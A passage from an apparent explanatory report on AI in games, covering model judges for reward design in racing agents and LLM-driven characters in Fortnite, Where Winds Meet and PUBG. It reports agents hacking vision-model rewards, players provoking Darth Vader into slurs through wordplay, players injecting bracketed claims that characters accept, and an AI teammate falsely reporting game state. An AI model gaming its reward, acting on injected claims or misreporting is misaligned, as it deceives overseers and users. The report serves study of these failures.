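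Next, GPT-4.1, a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text), compares the five agents in all ten pairs. It receives up to three minutes of video of each agent, in 15-second clips, and the game's data for each frame. It describes the two agents' clips side by side, and a language model picks the better agent from the descriptions. The Bradley-Terry model turns the ten choices into a ranking.

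Finally, a person watches the top agent and writes comments, which go into the next round's prompt along with the reward code and a record of the training. The person assesses only one agent per round. After four rounds, the researchers train a final agent for the full duration.

### What the human comments added

Ma and colleagues ran the full system ten times, and did the same with two reduced versions.

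| Version | Runs that produced a rule-abiding agent | Runs that beat GT Sophy's average placing |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge and human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Human comments only, with one reward per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model judge, with a language model writing the comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Replacing the human comments cut the number of rule-abiding agents from ten to three, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Removing the model judge and the filter cut it only to eight, which could easily be due to chance. The judge may have helped the system find faster agents, but the person seems to have done most to keep them within the rules.

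The filter probably contributed little. It took about 100 comparisons for its scores to become comfortably better than chance at predicting which reward would produce the preferred agent. Each run collected only 40, and the filter did its final sorting after the first 30.

The system also trained one agent to race in reverse and another to drift as much as possible, each from a one-sentence instruction. Sony's engineers had never designed a reward for either behaviour. For ordinary racing, all 200 rewards the researchers analysed covered progress, collisions and track limits, as GT Sophy's does. GPT-4o may have learned about GT Sophy from published accounts, so a game without a famous agent would be a harder test.

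Choosing the weights remained difficult. The researchers adjusted the weights of a poor reward until it matched their best reward almost perfectly on recorded drives. The retrained agent finished higher but collided more, so close agreement on old recordings doesn't guarantee that a new agent will behave well.

### What counted as sportsmanship

In these results, "rule-abiding" means that an agent spent no more time touching other cars, and no more time off the course, than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Contact time is a crude measure of conduct because it doesn't capture how hard the cars hit or any blocking without contact. The researchers also kept only the middle half of each agent's 100 races, ranked by performance, which could hide its worst behaviour.

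Every race used the same car and track, with the game's 19 built-in drivers as opponents. One of the researchers wrote all the human comments. The experiment shows that the system can match GT Sophy on two measurable quantities, but nobody has shown that people would find its agents fair. The agents that Muslimani and colleagues trained to drive aggressively or timidly aren't evidence of this either, because the comparisons used to train them came from counts of things like collisions, not from human judges.

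Ma and colleagues tested the model's judgments against those of ten people who knew the game. These people compared pairs of agents, and at least two of them judged each pair.

| Who or what was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| People with one another | 79% |
| Model with people, using video and game data | 74% |
| Model with people, using game data only | 71% |
| Model with people, using video only | 63% |

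The full judge came close to the human level, given that a coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Most of its accuracy came from the game's exact measurements, which a studio can supply, whereas the human judges had only the video.

The instruction also combined winning with sportsmanship. Some of the agreement may reflect that people and the model could both tell which agent was faster. To find out whether the model can judge conduct, researchers would have to ask about conduct separately, preferably with pairs of equally fast agents.

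Sony AI writes that this work makes it possible to automate reward design where people can specify the objective in words. Sportsmanship is easy to name as an objective, but stewards still have to judge each incident in context.

### Newer judges

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were old models by 2026, and newer ones can judge some aspects of gameplay about as well as people. In *State World Models* (2026), a model answered two factual questions about each of 102 game clips. It agreed with the majority of human raters 91% of the time on one question and 86% on the other, about as often as people agreed with one another. In *PlaySuite* (2026), a model rated players' progress on a five-level scale. It came within one level of individual human raters 90% of the time, and human raters came that close to each other 93% of the time.

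Ordinary code is still better than a model at checking the facts it can check. *SWE-Game* (2026) compared two ways of checking whether games worked correctly. Automated tests that ran the games reached 93% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on correct and faulty behaviour), and a model watching video reached 78%. A racing studio should therefore let the game count contacts and use a model only to interpret them, if it uses one at all.

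General models have struggled with interpretation. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on difficult road scenes by asking them which of two possible paths for a car people would prefer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 were right about 55% of the time, no better than a fixed set of driving rules. Their successors may do better.

The researchers then trained a small model to decide which rules matter in a scene, while ordinary code measures how well the car follows each one. The final score is

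$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}$$

where $s_m$ is the car's score on rule *m*, $w_m$ is the rule's usual weight and $g_m$ is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the rule applies. Suppose a car crosses a lane marking to get round roadworks. It scores 1 for safety, with a weight of 3, and 0 for lane keeping, with a weight of 1 (made-up numbers). Fixed rules give it 0.75. If the model sets *g* to 0 for lane keeping, the score rises to 1.

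This judge's verdicts matched people's 83% of the time. The same division of labour would suit racing, where a bump on a crowded first corner should be judged differently from one on an empty straight. The judge still depends on human work, because its training used people's verdicts on 10,732 stretches of driving. Sun and colleagues haven't yet used it as a reward.

General models may do better with simpler etiquette. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), 54 people chose a walking path through each of several photographed scenes. A model's two most frequent choices matched people's main choices in most scenes. But each scene offered only three or four paths, so picking two at random would include the most popular one at least half the time.

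*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) is the most thorough recent test of automated reward design. It covers 21 simulated control tasks, mostly for robots. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards and, in some methods, also judged the results. One of those methods came second out of eight, although it did not use the benchmark's own scores. The winner was a version of the same method that used the benchmark's reward to choose between candidates.

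Two of the researchers also rated clips of the trained robots. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for whether a robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 for how natural it looked. If two colleagues disagree that much about natural movement, a studio can't expect one model to match everybody's judgment of whether an overtake is fair.

The model was also least accurate when rating the best robots. On a scale from 0 to 1, its completion ratings for high-scoring robots differed from the benchmark's scores by 0.42 on average, almost double its error on weaker ones. The human raters' error stayed near 0.23 for both groups. The model's weakness matters because a studio choosing its final agent has to compare good candidates.

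Model judges agree with people more when their judgments are averaged over many cases. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), which tests systems that make videos by writing code, found that model judges ranked whole systems much as people did, but agreed with people on only 73% of individual pairs of videos, and on 63% when the scores were close. A studio could similarly use a model to discard bad agents after hundreds of races, and have people examine the few that remain.

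### Agents that exploit the judge

A judge that is accurate on ordinary recordings may still fail as a reward, because the agent can learn to exploit its mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm using a vision-language model's judgments of whether it had finished an assembly task as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often marked the task as complete too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the part.

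The researchers reduced these false positives by having a second model rewrite the judge's instructions, using three to ten demonstrations for each task. They scored each version of the instructions by

$$\text{true-negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true-positive rate}$$

so wrongly approving a failure mattered 100 times as much as missing a success. That priority would make sense for conduct too. A judge that misses a good overtake slows learning down, but one that approves ramming teaches the agent to ram. The new instructions improved learning in simulation and worked on a real robot. However, it is much easier to demonstrate a finished assembly than every kind of bullying.

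A model that watches the agent can also catch exploits that a numerical score misses. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a simulated humanoid to push a package gently to a target. A system that revised its rewards using only numbers produced a robot that threw or kicked the package there. When GPT-5 also watched videos of the robot's behaviour, the resulting robot pushed the package properly. But the researchers used another model, GPT-4.1, to measure how well robots followed instructions across their tasks, so both models could miss the same failures.

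Video can also fail to show the harm. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's hand-written reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. People watching the clips found it hard to judge contact, and a model given the same clips would probably struggle too.

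Software that detects reward hacking offers some protection. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested a set of detectors on 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled. The detectors caught 82% of the hacking cases, and 78% of their alarms were correct. Countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 55% in controlled tests, but Shihab and colleagues expect them to work less well in practice, partly because agents adapt.

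Some of the most direct detectors compare the agent's reward with its score on the true objective, which experts defined for each task. A studio has no such score for sportsmanship, and if it had one, it could train the agent on it. Other detectors look for unusual sequences of actions. These might catch a new way of ramming people, but they might also flag a clever overtake.

### A test with players

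None of these experiments had people play against an agent that a model had judged. A studio could do this by training two sets of racing agents with the same system and the same amount of computing. People would make the comparisons and write the comments for one set, and models would do both for the other.

Beginners and experts would then race both kinds of agent without knowing which was which, and could provoke them freely. After each race, they would say whether the opponent had treated them fairly and, separately, whether they had enjoyed the race. Stewards would review the incidents from both drivers' viewpoints. The races should include cars and tracks that were not used to develop the judge, because a judge can look much better on familiar cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose agreement with people fell from 80% on the small sample used to tune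 it to 52% on the full set.

The studio should then train the second set for several more rounds on the model's verdicts and repeat the races. If the model's scores for these agents kept rising while the players' ratings stalled or fell, the agents would be exploiting flaws in the model's judging. If players still rated both sets similarly, and both committed similar numbers of serious offences, including against beginners, software could take over the routine judging for that game.

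Measuring rare offences would require the most races. If stewards found no serious offence in 3,000 independent races, the studio could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. A game that hosts a million races a day could still have nearly 1,000 serious offences daily at such a rate.

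## Do these methods work for characters that talk?

The methods for limiting what an agent can do still work well for a character that talks, but controlling what it says is harder. A racing game records every contact between cars, so a studio can at least count the collisions it wants to prevent. When a character makes up its own lines, the harm may be a slur, bad medical advice or a friendship that a lonely child comes to depend on, and the game doesn't automatically flag any of these. Studios have few defences against an unhealthy bond beyond forbidding certain roles and keeping the character's memory short.

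### How a talking character works

A large language model (LLM) writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. To turn one into a character, a developer describes the character and connects the model to the game. Epic Games, the company behind the shooter Fortnite, offers a tool called Conversations for doing this on islands, the game worlds that developers build inside Fortnite. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* suggests characters such as a grumpy cat who is sure that aliens abducted its owner.

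Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) shows how the parts work together in its example of a gatekeeper, who lets players into a castle if they have reached a certain level and can convince him that they are worthy.

- **Persona:** the developer writes down his personality, what he knows and how he talks.
- **Game state:** the island's code adds facts during play, such as the player's level.
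- **Memory:** he can refer to what has already happened in the session, but the model's session clears after each round.
- **Speech:** the model receives the player's voice and writes a reply, which a separate system reads aloud.
- **Permitted actions:** the model can also fill in a value, such as "admit: yes", and the developer's code then opens the gates.

The model can't open anything the developer hasn't connected to such a value, just as the rat in Orkin's experiment couldn't attack without an attack action. A careful developer would also have ordinary code check the player's level, so the model judges only the plea.

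A teammate in a shooter needs many more actions. Krafton, the publisher of PUBG: Battlegrounds, built one called PUBG Ally, which runs on the player's computer. Krafton's developers explained how it works in an interview with NVIDIA, whose technology Ally uses. Speech recognition turns the player's words into text, and the game supplies a written description of the match. A small language model takes both as input and produces speech and game actions. It runs whenever the player speaks or a relevant event occurs, so Ally can speak first.

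According to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*, the hardest technical problem was keeping Ally's speech and actions from contradicting each other. Krafton combined one system for quick reactions with another for judgements that depend on context.

### Darth Vader's first day

On 16 May 2025, Epic added a Darth Vader to Fortnite that players could recruit to their squad and talk to. He spoke in an AI version of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. The Walt Disney Company published a statement of support from Jones's family.

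Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that the character used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, with Epic's own instructions and filters on top. Someone who looked through the game's code found bans on romantic and sexual language, politics, negative comments about body image and much else. Yet that same day, a player swore at Vader and he swore back. In another clip he appeared to use an anti-gay slur.

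Epic replied that Vader was responding to a prompt about "carcinogens" and that it had changed the system so he wouldn't respond that way again. The player presumably got him to say the slur through an old slang word for a cigarette. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes other clips from the launch of him making offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people.

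Some made-up numbers show why several layers of protection can still fail within hours. Suppose the instructions fail in one out of 100 attempts to provoke a forbidden line, and the filter misses one in 50 of those lines. If the two failures are unrelated, one attempt in 5,000 succeeds. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^n$$

A player who tries 20 times has a 0.4% chance of succeeding. If 1,000 players each try 20 times, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds, and that player can post the clip. The instructions and the filter probably don't fail independently, because a question that gets round the instructions by looking innocent may get past the filter for the same reason.

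Epic limited each player's attempts to make Vader break the rules. If someone kept trying, Vader would leave the squad, and the player couldn't recruit him again in that session. This hinders one determined player but does little when many players are trying.

Epic executive Saxs Persson told Peters in *A lot more AI characters are coming to Fortnite* that the launch was a "learning experience". He said the company does its best on the first day, but that being ready to fix problems quickly matters more. This approach seems reasonable for swearing, since most people who provoked Vader hoped he would swear. It is a poor policy for harms that one player suffers in private, because no clip will circulate to alert the company.

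### Rules for thousands of other characters

Epic then gave the same kind of technology to outside developers. It released Conversations for testing on 16 April 2026, and Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) records a new rule from the same day. Under Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026), a developer may not create a persona

- designed to give medical or mental health guidance
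- that plays a date, romantic partner "or other intimate companion"
- designed to get round Epic's safety systems.

The persona also has to suit the island's age rating. Developers who break the rules can lose their accounts.

The tool is no longer experimental. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) announced that developers could offer these characters to the public from that date, and Epic Games' *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes* confirms the change. Epic supplies ready-made voices and personalities for 36 Fortnite characters. It has locked 17 of them, including Peely, so developers can't change their personalities.

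Banning a role is easier than detecting harmful romance line by line, because a reviewer can read the persona before any player meets it. But a relationship can also develop from what the player says. A player can tell the grumpy cat about a breakup every evening, even though its developer never designed it as a confidant. The rule covers only how the character is designed, so Epic's filters have to handle conversations like these.

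Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes the other safeguards. If a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, the character tells them to seek professional help. Parents control whether a child can use AI features that communicate by voice or text, and players can report a character. According to the page, Epic now hosts the language models itself, whereas the April version used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Developers who had tested a persona on the old model therefore had reason to test it again.

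Epic doesn't store players' audio, and it receives a text log of a conversation only if the player reports the character. This protects children's privacy, but it also prevents anyone from looking back through months of conversations for signs of dependence, and the players most attached to a character are the least likely to report it.

Developers receive figures for how many players talk to their characters and how often, and they can earn payouts based on engagement with their islands. A developer who keeps rewriting a persona to raise those figures is doing by hand roughly what training does with a reward, and the figures rise in the same way whether players are having fun or becoming dependent. Epic's ban on intimate companions rules out the most obvious way to exploit this, but it might still allow a needy friend who sulks whenever the player leaves.

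A character could also manipulate players into buying things. On Vader's first day, a player filmed him beside an officially licensed Jeep. Vader asked whether the Jeep Wrangler was proving uninspiring, and when the player agreed, he called the Force a better ally. A character that can turn a player against a car could presumably also persuade a child to buy an outfit. Epic doesn't currently support Conversations on brand islands, which removes some of the temptation to use characters for selling.

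### Talking a character into things

Players of Where Winds Meet, a martial arts game released worldwide in November 2025, can chat freely with many of its characters, who set tasks and send gifts to players they have befriended. PCGamesN describes two ways to get the gifts without doing the tasks, one of which is to repeat the character's last few words as a question. For example, if a character tells the player to find the buried treasure chest, the player replies "The buried treasure chest?" and keeps answering this way until the character says thank you and ends the conversation.

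The other trick exploits the characters' habit of describing their own actions in brackets. A player types in brackets that they have handed over the item, and the character accepts this. The model receives both players' claims and facts supplied by the game as text, which makes them hard to distinguish. As with the gatekeeper, the remedy is to let ordinary code check whether the player has the treasure.

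Some players were crueller. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* describes one who told a character called Zhao Dali that she was pregnant with his child, demanded child support and then said the child had died. He went along with all of it. Another player asked him what to cook with ketchup and potatoes. He suggested frying the potatoes, then said that tomatoes weren't known in China at the time.

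These episodes did little harm, and GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?* notes that the chatbots don't affect the main story or replace its major characters. But a player who can persuade a character that he is a father may also persuade one that the player is an adult, or that the two have been in love for years. A studio therefore has to take a player's age from the account, never from the conversation.

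The characters can also act on what players say. *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature* (De Meo) includes the example of a character who attacks a player after repeated taunts. Most players would probably call that fair. But if the model mistook a joke or accented speech for an insult, the character would attack the player without provocation.

### PUBG's teammate

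Krafton showed Ally at the CES technology fair in January 2025, according to Engadget's *PUBG will get AI-powered NPCs*. The public could first play with it in a beta that opened on 17 June 2026 and ran for about two weeks. The beta paired each player with a teammate named Ella, who could fetch equipment, revive the player, fight and talk.

PCGamesN's *PUBG's new AI teammate is somehow more useless than my friends* describes the writer's bad experience with Ella, the game's AI teammate. Ella marked an enemy more than 200 metres away, but when the writer asked her to shoot, she replied that no enemies were in sight. She later reported that a crate of supplies had gone when it was still there, and an enemy shot the writer on the way to it while Ella watched. One person's matches can't show how often this happens, but they illustrate the problem of keeping speech and action consistent. A teammate's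 false report can lose a match, just as bad aim can.

Ella also refused to discuss anything outside the game, including recipes and tourist attractions. This prevents many harmful conversations but makes her somewhat less enjoyable company. The writer missed being able to complain about football, as friends do between fights. The racing agent that parked at the roadside is a more extreme example of the same trade-off.

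Ally is still in development. In July 2026, after the beta, Krafton's Sung Jun-sik told reporters that players dislike bots that are too good (곽, 2026, *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표*). His team was still considering several levels of ability, from a bot that fills an empty place to one that plays as well as a person.

Krafton also wants Ally to remember players from one session to the next, which Fortnite's characters can't do. Memory would improve Ella as a teammate more than any other feature, because she could learn, for example, that someone prefers to play cautiously. It would also make her feel more like a friend, so players would be more likely to become attached to her.

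### What each safeguard can miss

Each safeguard in these games belongs to one of the approaches that studios use for agents that race or fight.

| Safeguard | Approach it belongs to | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written persona and list of banned topics | hand-written tactics | forbidden lines that players reach through an innocent topic |
| Fixed list of actions | hand-written tactics | harmful speech, and actions based on a player's false claims |
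| Filters on what the player says and what the character answers | limits outside the reward | wordplay, and harm that builds up from harmless lines |
| Replacing a dangerous reply, for instance with advice to seek help | limits outside the reward | distress that the player expresses indirectly |
| Age limits and parental permission | limits outside the reward | accounts with a false age, and vulnerable adults |
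| Player reports | human judgement | harm that the player enjoys or doesn't notice |

Written instructions are much weaker for talking characters than in a behaviour tree. Halo 2's noncombatant style rules out attacking, whereas writing "never swear" in a persona only makes swearing less likely. The two look equally readable, but a reviewer can work out what the character will do only from the first.

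A filter acts as a shield for speech, and it has to finish before the character speaks because a slur can't be taken back once it is spoken. Checking one sentence at a time keeps the conversation quick, but a character can flatter, isolate and pressure someone without any single sentence being objectionable. Checking the whole conversation would catch more of this but take longer, and Epic was already working to shorten its characters' response times in April.

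Replacing a reply is usually kinder than blocking it. A player who mentions suicide and gets no reply may feel rejected, so Epic's characters direct the player to help instead. Replacement could also handle smaller problems, such as swapping a villain's insult for one that suits a children's game. But a replacement won't help much if the character's next reply ignores what the player confided.

When a character's good conduct comes from training with a reward, the company that made the language model has usually done that training. These companies commonly use human ratings, as DeepMind did with its Playhouse agents, and a studio that uses a finished model inherits the resulting behaviour. Raters tend to like agreeable answers, so this training can make a character more agreeable, which is useful for a shopkeeper but risky for a companion.

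Epic's parental control covers AI features across its products, so a parent who allows a child to talk to a comic cat also allows conversations with characters the parent has never heard of. Even so, parental permission is the only safeguard in the table that works before the first conversation, and it doesn't depend on software correctly interpreting what anyone meant.

### What players' reactions can tell us

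Persson argues for these characters because "the responses are literally endless", so every player has a different experience. He was talking about Mr. Buttons, a demonstration character whose only aim is to persuade the player to press a large red button. Many players agree with Persson. Notebookcheck reports on a viral post that called the conversations in Where Winds Meet a "dream come true", and on replies from people who said they had never had such emotional exchanges with a game character.

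Testers also cannot read every line before release, because the characters' possible responses are endless. Other critics object to the quality of the writing or to the loss of work for actors. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a legal complaint over Vader's AI voice. Epic says professional actors agreed to the use of their performances for its 36 newer voices, though it is unclear whether those actors belong to a union (VGC, *Fortnite has started adding AI voices to its NPCs*, 2026).

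Very little of this is evidence about harm. People post the funniest, most moving or most offensive conversations, so viral clips can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. Reviewers usually play only a few matches with a character. Even Krafton's beta, which had players all over the world, lasted only two weeks.

Short sessions can show whether a character is fun, whether it makes sense and how easily players can provoke it, but not whether someone will still be talking to it in six months or will have stopped seeing friends. Novelty also distorts the results in both directions, since some people spend their first hour trying to break the character and lose interest once they succeed.

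Studying attachment would mean following players for months and asking about their sleep, moods and friendships as well as the game. It would also require a comparison group without the character, because lonely people may talk to it more in the first place. Studies of children should report results for the heaviest users separately, because an average could hide the few who became dependent.

### Platform rules and the law

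Outside rules fill some of the gaps, although most were written for other products. Valve, which runs the PC game shop Steam, introduced rules in January 2024 for content that AI generates while a game is running. Developers have to tell Valve what guardrails stop the AI from producing illegal content, and players can report such content through Steam. Valve also said it would not accept games in which live AI generates adult-only sexual content. These rules would catch the worst speech, but they would not stop a companion from flattering players, which is legal.

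California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they aren't talking to a human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

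The law exempts a bot that is a feature of a video game if it talks only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics. Ella fits that description well when she refuses to talk about recipes, but Zhao Dali fits it badly because he gives advice on potatoes. Players can also build a lasting relationship with him, whereas a Fortnite character that forgets everyone after each round may not count as a companion at all. If it does, a court might have to decide whether telling a player to seek help counts as discussing self-harm. If that counted, the exemption could perversely encourage studios to ignore a player in distress.

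The European Union's AI Act has a broader ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025. It forbids AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also forbids exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Mr. Buttons is manipulative by design, but pressing a red button causes no harm. A character that used a child's affection to sell outfits would be much closer to being banned, and the dispute would be over whether the harm was significant.

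The Act also requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It set August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement. Few adults will mistake a talking cat for a person, but they could mistake a teammate with a human voice for one, particularly in a game where the other voices belong to real players. Disclosure is easy to provide and prevents that deception, but the players who wrote about their emotional conversations in Where Winds Meet already knew they were talking to software.
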